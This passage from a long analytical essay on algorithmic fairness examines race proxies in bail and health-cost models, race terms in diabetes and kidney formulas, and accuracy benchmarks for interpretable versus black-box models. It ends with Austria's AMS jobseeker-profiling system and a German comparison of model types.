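Deleting race raised the Black share by 5.9 points, and averaging it out added only another 0.9. At a 70% release rate, averaging it out added 0.4 points, and the version based on white defendants did very slightly worse than deleting race. So in New York, the ordinary practice of leaving race out produced most of the increase. The proxy effects that Yang and Dobbie call substantial are real but fairly small, at least in this model.

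They estimate that averaging out race would have released 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years, with 76 more missed court appearances. Both figures seem to be twice what they should be. They match the differences in the table multiplied by all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, but the simulation releases only half of the defendants. Halving them gives about 1,700 more defendants released and 38 more missed appearances, which is still a small increase in missed appearances for each additional person released.

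A more accurate alternative is to use race in the predictions and then set a different threshold for each group. Yang and Dobbie favour this approach on statistical grounds but doubt that it is legal. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. They think their own method should survive a legal challenge, because two people who differ only in race get the same score. But an organisation needs data on race to use their method, and American rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race.

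The correction also depends on the type of model, which weakens the claim that the type doesn't matter. In a linear model, race has one weight, and the analyst can average it out. The legal scholar Talia Gillis found that the lasso keeps race in some random samples of the data and drops it in others, so the correction depends on which sample is drawn. Yang and Dobbie answer that the analyst can first remove race's statistical association with each input and then train any model on the adjusted data. They expect this to work but say it needs more research.

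One reason for doubt is that two variables can each be unrelated to race but reveal it in combination, as in John and colleagues' constructed case. Adjusting each variable separately would leave that combination intact. A neural network or a deep tree could still detect it, while a model that only adds up its variables could not.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A biased label is harder to correct, because the error is in what the model is trained to predict. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, organisations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital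 with the patients' medical records.

The algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile enter the programme automatically, and doctors consider enrolling others above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

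The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs but trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination. The algorithm therefore tended to give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

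They then trained three new models with the same method and inputs, which again excluded race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
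| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is the best evidence that data can matter more than the type of model, because the Black share nearly doubled while the type stayed the same. The study is better known for estimating that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the number of illnesses that patients turned out to have, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, and left out sick white patients below the cut-off. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

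A readable model trained to predict cost would very probably have made the same mistake. This year's cost is likely to be the best predictor of next year's, so a short points table would probably include it, and it is lower for Black patients than for other patients who are equally ill. A table that counted only diagnoses would give patients with the same diagnoses the same score, even if it were trained to predict cost. But someone would have to decide to leave past costs out, because an algorithm that chooses variables for their accuracy would probably include them.

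Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, reports that Julian Nyarko and colleagues found that arrests are a poor measure of danger to the public because they depend on geography as well as behaviour. Including people's neighbourhoods can therefore make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at identifying dangerous people. Using fewer variables could make the model fairer, but its measured accuracy would fall.

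It is less clear that people would have questioned the cost label sooner if the model had been readable. The label isn't part of the formula, and in this case it was already known. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A points table that gave many points for past spending might have led a nurse to ask why spending was treated as a sign of illness, but that is speculation. Doctors who reviewed individual patients corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

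Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find the problem because they had access to scores, costs and medical records for the same patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million people and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias by changing the label, without changing how they fit the model.

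### Diabetes risk without race

Ignoring race helped Black defendants in New York, but it appears to have the opposite effect in diabetes screening. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used data on 18,000 American adults to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index (BMI), with and without race and ethnicity. The paper assumed that screening is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 1.5%, because a test takes time and money.

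The model without race estimates a diabetes risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, so a doctor who followed it would not offer a test, although nearly 2% of such patients have diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimates a risk of 1.9%, so the patient gets a test, although the true rate is 1.3%. Overall, the model misses nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from screening on average, and about 9% of white patients get a test that isn't worthwhile. It also underestimates the risk for Black and Hispanic patients. Adding race largely removes these errors.

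A neural network given only age and BMI would make the same mistakes. One given many more columns might do better, because redundant encoding could let it partly infer a patient's ethnicity. Yang and Dobbie's correction would still underestimate the Asian patient's risk, because it gives everyone the same value for race.

Forcing equal screening rates doesn't help either. With race in the model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above the 1.5% threshold. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of about 1% and turn away Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5%.

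The harm to each patient is smaller than these percentages might suggest, because most of the errors affect people near the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of a test are nearly equal. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to leave race out, such as avoiding the idea that racial differences are biological, but they argue that doing so harms patients in every group.

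Race also made predictions slightly more accurate in New York, but the predictions are used differently. A higher score gets a patient a test, whereas it may keep a defendant in jail because other people of the same race missed court.

### The race term in kidney formulas

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. The formulas fit on one line and also use age and sex. For years, they included race too. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

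The multiplier could delay treatment. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their filtration rate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the multiplier had a final estimate of 20.9 and did not qualify, while a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine qualified at 18.

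*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* adds the objection that race is a social category and a poor proxy for biology. Using a single multiplier also assumes that Black patients everywhere differ from other patients by the same amount. The Black participants in the American research were African Americans, while a European group recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

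The case against removing race from the formula is about accuracy. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published the replacement formula in 2021, checked the old and new formulas against direct measurements. The old formula overestimated the filtration rate of Black participants by a median of 3.7 units and that of other participants by 0.5. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 for Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 for others. The typical error for Black participants stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for everyone else grew.

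Whether that is fairer depends on how doctors use the estimate. A low estimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug dose or turn down a healthy kidney donor. Better measurement eases this conflict. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to creatinine made race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the differences between groups.

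In June 2022, the American transplant network required hospitals to use race-free estimates of kidney function for new patients on the waiting list. This did not help Black patients whom the old race-based formula had already delayed, so hospitals later had to recalculate their waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined the results at one transplant centre in April 2024. Of 274 eligible Black patients, 109 had gained waiting time, 2.7 years on average and 21 years in one case. Another 104 gained none because the centre lacked the old laboratory results it needed, and nine had died.

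### What a printed weight can show

Defenders of transparent models can accept most of this and still reply that if proxies are unavoidable, people should at least be able to see which ones a model uses and how much weight it gives them.

The kidney formula partly supports their view. The race multiplier was published, so any doctor could work out how it changed a particular patient's result, and the kidney specialists' task force had a specific number to debate. But the 2009 formula was in print for 12 years before its replacement appeared, so a visible race term can last a long time when experts think it is justified.

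Proxies are harder to spot than an explicit race term. Someone who reads the New York model can see that a drink-driving charge lowers a defendant's risk by 7.2 points, but not that 0.8 of those points come from race. An auditor with data on race can find this by refitting the model with race included and taking the difference between the charge's weights in the two models. A neural network has no single weight for a drink-driving charge, so the auditor would have to compare predictions instead.

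Printed weights also help people tell which suspicious variables matter. In the New York model, county income has little effect on the gap between Black and white scores, though it looks like an obvious proxy for race. The average Black defendant's county of arrest had an average income $8,200 lower, but the model adds only 0.4 points of risk for each extra $10,000, so income slightly lowers the average Black defendant's score. Past missed court dates matter far more. Each one adds 2.4 points, and Black defendants had missed about one more on average, which accounts for roughly the whole difference between the average Black and white scores in the model without race.

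A court that knows this can ask why people miss their hearings. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that many people cite transport problems, and that Black residents of Boston tend to live further from the courthouse than white residents. If something similar is true in New York, the score partly measures how hard it is for defendants to get to court, and the city could offer them rides.

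## How much accuracy a transparent model gives up

Better data and labels help any type of model, but a court or lender still has to choose a type. If the readable one is less accurate, lenders will refuse loans to more good borrowers, and more sick patients will go without a test.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or missed payments. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) gives the opposite view, common in banking, that lenders often have to give up interpretability to get better predictions. Logistic regression is easy to interpret, but it may predict less well than random forests and boosted trees.

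Estimates of the accuracy lost differ partly because they compare models of different complexity. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) describe the price as a curve showing the best performance a model can reach at each permitted level of complexity. A tree with three questions and an additive model with 40 curves are far apart on that curve, yet both count as interpretable in most benchmarks.

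### Many models that predict almost equally well

Rudin's main argument is that if very many models predict almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's error. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

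Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr later made this more precise. Suppose every complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that makes nearly the same predictions. A Rashomon set large enough to contain all the models close to some complex model must then contain a simple one. Analysts can rarely measure the set's size directly, but it is probably large if trees, boosted trees and neural networks all reach about the same accuracy on the same table of data.

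Noisy outcomes help simple models. Suppose that luck reverses a share ρ of outcomes, equally often for everyone, as when a reliable borrower loses a job and defaults. If a model is wrong about people's underlying tendencies a share e of the time, its measured error is

(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Without noise, a complex model with a 5% error rate beats a simple one with a 10% error rate by five percentage points. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their error rates become 32% and 34%, and the gap shrinks to two points. Noise also gives a complex model more chance patterns to fit, which makes it less accurate on new cases. Reoffending and loan default depend on many things that no dataset records, which may be why black boxes had no significant advantage in the Broward and Kentucky comparisons.

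The argument assumes that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, and the only practical way to test this is to fit some simple models and compare their accuracy. The argument is weak where luck plays little part, such as in deciding whether a chess position is a win. Some apparent noise is also missing information, so a simple model may become less accurate than a complex one when a lender buys better data.

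### Additive models against black boxes

In the best-known recent test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model extensively, for a total of 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This claim is fairly modest, because it could hold even if black boxes were more accurate on some datasets and some additive models did badly.

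*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and also found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more variables, though their advantage shrank over time. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explainable boosting machine (EBM) had a better average rank than XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, on a collection of tables where the task is to predict a number.

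Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several variables in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. An extension of the constructed case from John and colleagues has three 0/1 variables, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, any two of the variables give no information about the label, so an additive model can do no better than guessing, even with terms for pairs of variables. A tree with eight leaves can represent the rule exactly, although the CART algorithm would probably not find it.

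The largest study of readable models didn't include any black-box models. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with a numeric outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome. The EBM ranked first on both types, clearly for numeric outcomes and slightly for yes/no outcomes. Single trees, which they limited to six levels, ranked in the bottom group with linear models for numeric outcomes. For yes/no outcomes, most methods below the EBM performed too similarly to rank. These results can help a lender choose among readable models, but they don't show how much accuracy it loses by requiring one.

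Billa and colleagues also tested the models on data whose outcomes differed from those in the training data, as a lender's might in a recession. When the task was to predict a number, the EBM stayed among the top methods and single trees fell in the ranking.

The transparent models that do best in benchmarks may still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the EBM's terms for pairs of variables have such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each pair to a single smooth hill, which can be wider in some directions than others. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms. If Koike is right, some benchmarks understate how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can follow, though perhaps not by much.

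### Single trees and logistic regression

Simpler models have a more uneven record. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared them with black boxes on seven public datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every outcome equally, however rare. The last column is the boosted trees' score minus that of the better of the two simple models.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Single tree | Lead |
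|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Adult (income) | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Junk email | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| Ratings of cars | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Types of forest | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

On the three datasets about people's finances, one of the simple models comes within three points of boosted trees. Boosted trees lead by much more on the forest and gesture datasets, where the outcome depends on physical measurements. This pattern fits the argument about noise, but seven datasets are too few to establish it.

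The better simple model also varies by dataset. On German Credit, logistic regression beats even a random forest (0.657), while a single tree is seven points behind boosted trees. In predicting which customers will leave, the tree does well and logistic regression does badly. An analyst who tries only one readable method could therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Elhadri and colleagues count decision trees in general as interpretable, so the scores in the table may come from trees too long to read.

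One neural network ends in a weighted sum of features, most of which can be described with short rules. It nearly matched boosted trees on gestures (0.634) and logistic regression on German Credit (0.700). But explaining one credit decision means reading 19 rules on average, and the rules cover only some of the cases in which each feature is active.

### Tabular foundation models

For many tables, boosted trees are no longer as accurate as another kind of black box, the tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives it past cases and new applicants together, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training.

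*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, reports a rating of 1,866 for the new model on a benchmark of 51 datasets, compared with 1,404 for the best boosted trees. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 462-point gap means the new model should beat the boosted trees about 93% of the time. The ratings are based on how often a model wins and don't measure by how much.

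In lending, the best-performing method had a small lead over boosted trees. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764, compared with 0.750 for the best boosted trees. Given 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank about 14 more pairs correctly. Its lead was larger when there were few borrowers or few defaults.

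Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while the average error for logistic regression was 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues think the underestimate matters little when a lender only ranks applicants, but is a serious problem for a bank that uses the predictions to manage its overall risk.

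Foundation models are also weaker in some situations that lenders and hospitals often face. Prior Labs reports that an older type of neural network, carefully tuned, still did best on very large tables and on test cases from a later period than the training data or from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched these networks on later periods and new groups.

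Neither study compares a foundation model with an EBM or a single tree. An additive model that matched boosted trees in 2024 may now be less accurate than the best black box. If it also matches boosted trees on loan data, the gap may be about 0.014 in AUC, based on figures from Baesens and colleagues, but that is a guess from two separate comparisons.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a way to make foundation models partly readable, in which each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Accuracy on 55 datasets was about the same as for existing foundation models. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal. However, the network still determines which borrowers are similar, and nobody can read how it does so. If it treats applicants as similar because their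 other details suggest the same race, the list of past borrowers may not reveal that.

A foundation model can also help an analyst build a readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions* uses one to find combinations of variables worth adding to an additive model. Adding them narrows the accuracy gap with black-box models but gives people more to check.

### Rules short enough to remember

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested rules that a judge or doctor could apply without a computer. Their method picks a few variables one at a time, fits a logistic regression to them with a lasso penalty, and rounds the weights to whole numbers between −3 and 3. Across 21 public datasets, rules with up to five variables had an average AUC of 87%. Logistic regression with all the variables (20 on average) did about as well, while random forests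 did better, at 92%.

They also explain why dropping variables and rounding weights does so little damage. They treat the simple score as the full regression's score plus random noise, and assume that scores follow a bell curve among people with the same outcome. Then

AUC of simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. In their data γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90% to about 88%. The full model here is itself a regression, so the formula leaves out whatever a regression misses and a random forest finds. It also treats the errors as random, which is wrong if a dropped variable matters mainly for one group.

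The main example is a bail rule based on age and past missed court dates, built from 165,000 non-violent cases in a large American city.

| Age | Points | Missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with fewer than 3.5 points. A 19-year-old who has never missed court is released, while a 25-year-old who has missed one court date must post bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 79% of defendants without bail, compared with 69% under the judges, and that the share who miss court would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 variables.

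These figures depend on a model of how the defendants whom judges held would have behaved if released, because nobody knows. Jung and colleagues checked how much an unrecorded factor could change the results. A factor that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, typically changed the estimated rate of missed court dates by only half a percentage point.

An earlier version with five variables gave 3 points for unstable housing. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only the two variables that people generally accept in bail decisions. In this case, dropping a variable that counts against poor defendants had almost no effect on accuracy.

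This work follows a tradition in psychology associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that people often decide well by ignoring most of the information they have. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short rule list with one condition in each line. Laura Martignon, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Jan Woike reported in 2008 that such trees competed well with CART and logistic regression on 30 datasets, particularly when there was little training data. Small samples make estimates less reliable, which favors rules that need fewer of them. But CART and logistic regression are readable too, so the result doesn't show that these trees can match modern black boxes.

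### Loans, patients and images

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that invited teams to explain a black box trained on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It groups the data's 23 variables into themes such as missed payments, gives the applicant a score on each theme, and combines the scores in a weighted sum. The team reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks, and FICO gave the entry a special award.

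The contest shows that a black box is sometimes unnecessary, but its data suited a readable model. Credit analysts had already condensed each applicant's history into meaningful summaries, and one of the 23 variables was itself an outside risk estimate that an applicant could not interpret. The data did not include race or gender, so nobody could check whether the two kinds of model were equally accurate for different groups.

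In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting patients' outcomes. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by an amount equivalent to raising the AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. Some of the reported advantage of complex models may therefore come from poor testing. The review predates foundation models, and its machine-learning group included single decision trees as well as black boxes.

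Images and free text are harder for readable models. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, and the same tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. On a standard test with small photographs of ten kinds of object, a weighted sum of pixel values is right about 40% of the time, while neural networks are right more than 95% of the time. In text, a model that only counts words has trouble telling "no sign of cancer, but signs of infection" from "signs of cancer, but no infection".

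Rudin and others have built neural networks that compare parts of a new mammogram with parts of earlier ones, and they report that these networks are at least as accurate as ordinary ones on their data. A doctor can see which earlier cases the network used but can't follow how it measures similarity. No model whose whole calculation a person can follow comes close to neural networks in accuracy on images.

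### One percentage point in 100,000 decisions

Many of these gaps are small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If always predicting the most common outcome is wrong 20% of the time and the best black box is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of the black box's improvement is wrong 11% of the time, one percentage point more than the black box.

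For a large lender, losing one percentage point of accuracy affects many people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans, 20,000 of them would default, and the lender refuses 20,000. A black box that is right 85% of the time makes 15,000 mistakes. Because the lender refuses as many people as would default, it makes equal numbers of each kind of mistake, refusing 7,500 good borrowers and accepting 7,500 people who would default. A transparent model that is right 84% of the time makes 8,000 mistakes of each kind, so the lender refuses 500 more good borrowers and accepts 500 more people who would default.

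If a black box is right about 1,000 more applicants than a transparent model, the two may still disagree about far more than 1,000. They might disagree about 9,000, with the black box right about 5,000 and the transparent model right about the other 4,000. Switching to the black box would harm the 4,000 people whom the transparent model judged correctly. The lender may also recover some of the lost accuracy if applicants can spot and correct mistakes in the transparent model, and benchmarks don't measure that recovery.

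A study on a small dataset cannot reliably detect an accuracy gap of one percentage point. If two equally accurate models disagree about 100 of the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, chance alone will typically make one look about one point more accurate. A study on data of this size that finds no difference could therefore have missed one large enough to matter to a national lender.

The overall accuracy gap is the average of the gaps for each group, weighted by the group's size. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, a one-point overall gap could mean a ten-point loss for the minority and no loss for the majority. The comparison of ordinary and sparse additive models reported results by group, but few benchmarks do.

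Complex models don't necessarily help minorities most, either. In a 2022 paper, Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared logistic regression with a random forest on American mortgage records. The random forest lowered the estimated risk of default for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white borrowers. So if a lender had kept the logistic regression, the borrowers who missed out on cheaper loans would not have been mainly Black and Hispanic. This result doesn't show whose estimates became more accurate.

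## Two transparent systems in European public services

Benchmarks don't measure what happens once an office starts using a model. Two European offices tried readable models and published much of how they worked. Austria's employment agency tested a regression for deciding how much help to offer jobseekers, and the city of Amsterdam tested an additive model for deciding which welfare applicants to investigate. The Austrian model openly used sex and nationality, while Amsterdam's left out every protected attribute. Both offices have since given up their models.

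### Austria's equation for a jobseeker's chances

In October 2018 the Austrian employment agency, the AMS, announced that it would sort jobseekers into three groups by their chance of finding work. Synthesis Forschung, a research company in Vienna, built the model from the agency's records. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) sets out the thresholds and gives one of the equations with all its weights.

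| Group | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Less |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Less, with referral to an outside organisation |

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agency wanted to spend the most on the middle group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two groups.

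The printed equation is a logistic regression for the 66% threshold. It adds a person's weights into a total, z, and the chance of finding work is 1/(1 + e^−z). The total starts at 0.10, which gives a 52% chance. This is the result for a healthy Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age, works in services, lives in a district with a good job market, worked more than 1,028 days in the past four years and never registered as unemployed in that time. Some of the other weights are below.

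| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or older | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| Unemployed in three or four of them | +1.98 |

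Suppose a man matches the starting point except that he was briefly unemployed in one of the past four years. His total is 0.75, which gives him a 68% chance and puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a total of 0.61, which gives her a 65% chance and puts her in the middle group. If she also has care duties, her chance drops to 61%. The man's chance would stay at 68% if he had care duties, because the model counts them only for women.

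This is unequal treatment, but here it works in the woman's favour because the middle group gets the most help. At the other threshold, 25%, a similar deduction would push some women from the middle group into the low group, and they would lose help. The printed equation is not enough to work out how often that would happen, because this threshold depends on a separate long-term model.

The weight for women is also one of the smaller ones. It changes anyone's chance by at most about 3.5 percentage points, while being 50 or older can lower it by up to 17. The largest weight in the equation seems odd at first because it raises the chance of finding work for people who were unemployed in three or four of the past four years. A man with that history who otherwise matches the starting point has an 89% chance. He is probably a seasonal worker whose employer takes him back every year, but that is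 a guess.

### How much of the Austrian model was public

Allhutter and colleagues counted 96 models in the full system, one for each combination of two definitions of success, four types of employment record, and 12 points in a spell of unemployment at which the agency would recalculate the score. The 2018 document gave the weights for only one of these models. When a digital rights group asked for the others, AMS (2019) replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500.

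Even the printed regression equation was partly an illustration, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterholt, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025). It stood in for a procedure that sorted jobseekers into cells, and the agency never disclosed exactly how that procedure worked. Holl and colleagues describe the procedure's output as a table of 81,000 combinations of characteristics, each with its own chance of finding work. The public could therefore read only a small part of the Austrian model, even though it had a readable form.

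That part was enough to draw heavy press criticism of the −0.14 and the care variable. The Ombudsman Board, the Ombud for Equal Treatment and a member of parliament all questioned the agency or the government about the system. Critics could tell that sex affected the score without reverse-engineering it, which ProPublica had to do with COMPAS.

### The "harsh reality" defence

The agency did not deny that the model reproduced discrimination. It argued that the weights reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market and that leaving them out would produce false predictions. In its 2019 letter it gave the example of a 52-year-old man who lost an academic job after an illness and can no longer do that work. A model that ignored his age and health would rate his chances as excellent, the agency wrote, and he would hardly feel taken seriously. The agency's head likewise defended the care variable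 by arguing that care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects.

This is a reasonable defence of the predictions. If employers turn women down more often, a forecast that ignores sex will overestimate women's chances of finding work. In this system, that would move some of them into the high group, where they would lose help. Deleting the weight, as critics wanted, could therefore have hurt women near the upper threshold.

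The defence is much weaker at the lower threshold, where an accurate forecast of discrimination becomes a reason to give its victims less support. Allhutter and colleagues add that people who get less help will find less work, and that the agency would feed those results into the model in its yearly data update. The agency limited the damage for people under 25 by ruling that none of them could be placed in the low group. It also pointed to a policy of spending equally on men and women, but Allhutter and colleagues report that this policy ended.

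Advisers could overrule the score, which the agency called a "second opinion". How often they would have done so in practice is unclear.

Achterhold and colleagues ran what seems to be the first outside test against real outcomes. They used records of 678 jobseekers under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014, kept 30% for testing, and applied the weights the agency had published for young adults. In this version the weight for women is positive (+0.20), so young women are more likely than similar young men to land in the high group and miss out on help.

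The model was right for 67% of the people in the test. Predicting that nobody would find work in time would have been right about as often, since only about a third of them did. Young women found work more often than young men by nine percentage points, but the model put them in the high group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find work, it also wrongly put women in the high group more often than men, again by 19 points. These rates imply that only about 19 of the roughly 200 people in the test were in the high group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The test still makes it hard to say that the Austrian system was simply biased against women or in their favour, and the sign of the weight depended on which of the 96 models applied.

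### The ban and the 2025 ruling

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before the agency planned to introduce it nationwide. It objected that the system had no proper legal basis and amounted to prohibited profiling. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the agency that December, but the authority appealed and a higher court sent the case back. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the agency, because advisers kept full power to decide and could override the score.

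The project has ended despite this ruling. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, in autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed, work worth about €2.5 million. The agency's head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database of court rulings, describes the law correctly but concludes that the decision supports the "continued use" of a system that no longer exists.

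Publishing the weights led to two years of debate about sex and care duties, but the agency was still preparing to launch the system nationally when the ban came. The system was stopped by a dispute about its legal basis and how far it would influence advisers. The courts decided whether a human made the final decision, not whether the −0.14 weight was fair.

### Four kinds of model on the same German records

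Kopf also said that people today would probably use AI instead of regression. A German study suggests that the switch would do little to change which groups get help. For *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), Kern, Bach and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict which spells of unemployment would last more than a year. They used 157 variables, such as education, past wages and time out of work, but left out gender and nationality. They trained the models on German administrative records from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016.

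They then imagined three policies, in which an agency would help the 10% of people at highest risk, the 25% at highest risk, or the middle 50%. They modelled the last of these on Austria's policy. The last three columns of the table show the share of non-German jobseekers selected for help minus the share of Germans, in percentage points.

| Model | AUC | Top 10% | Top 25% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
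| Logistic regression | 0.700 | −7 | +1 | +20 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.760 | −6 | −9 | +23 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | −6 | −13 | +19 |
| Boosted trees | 0.770 | −6 | −12 | +23 |

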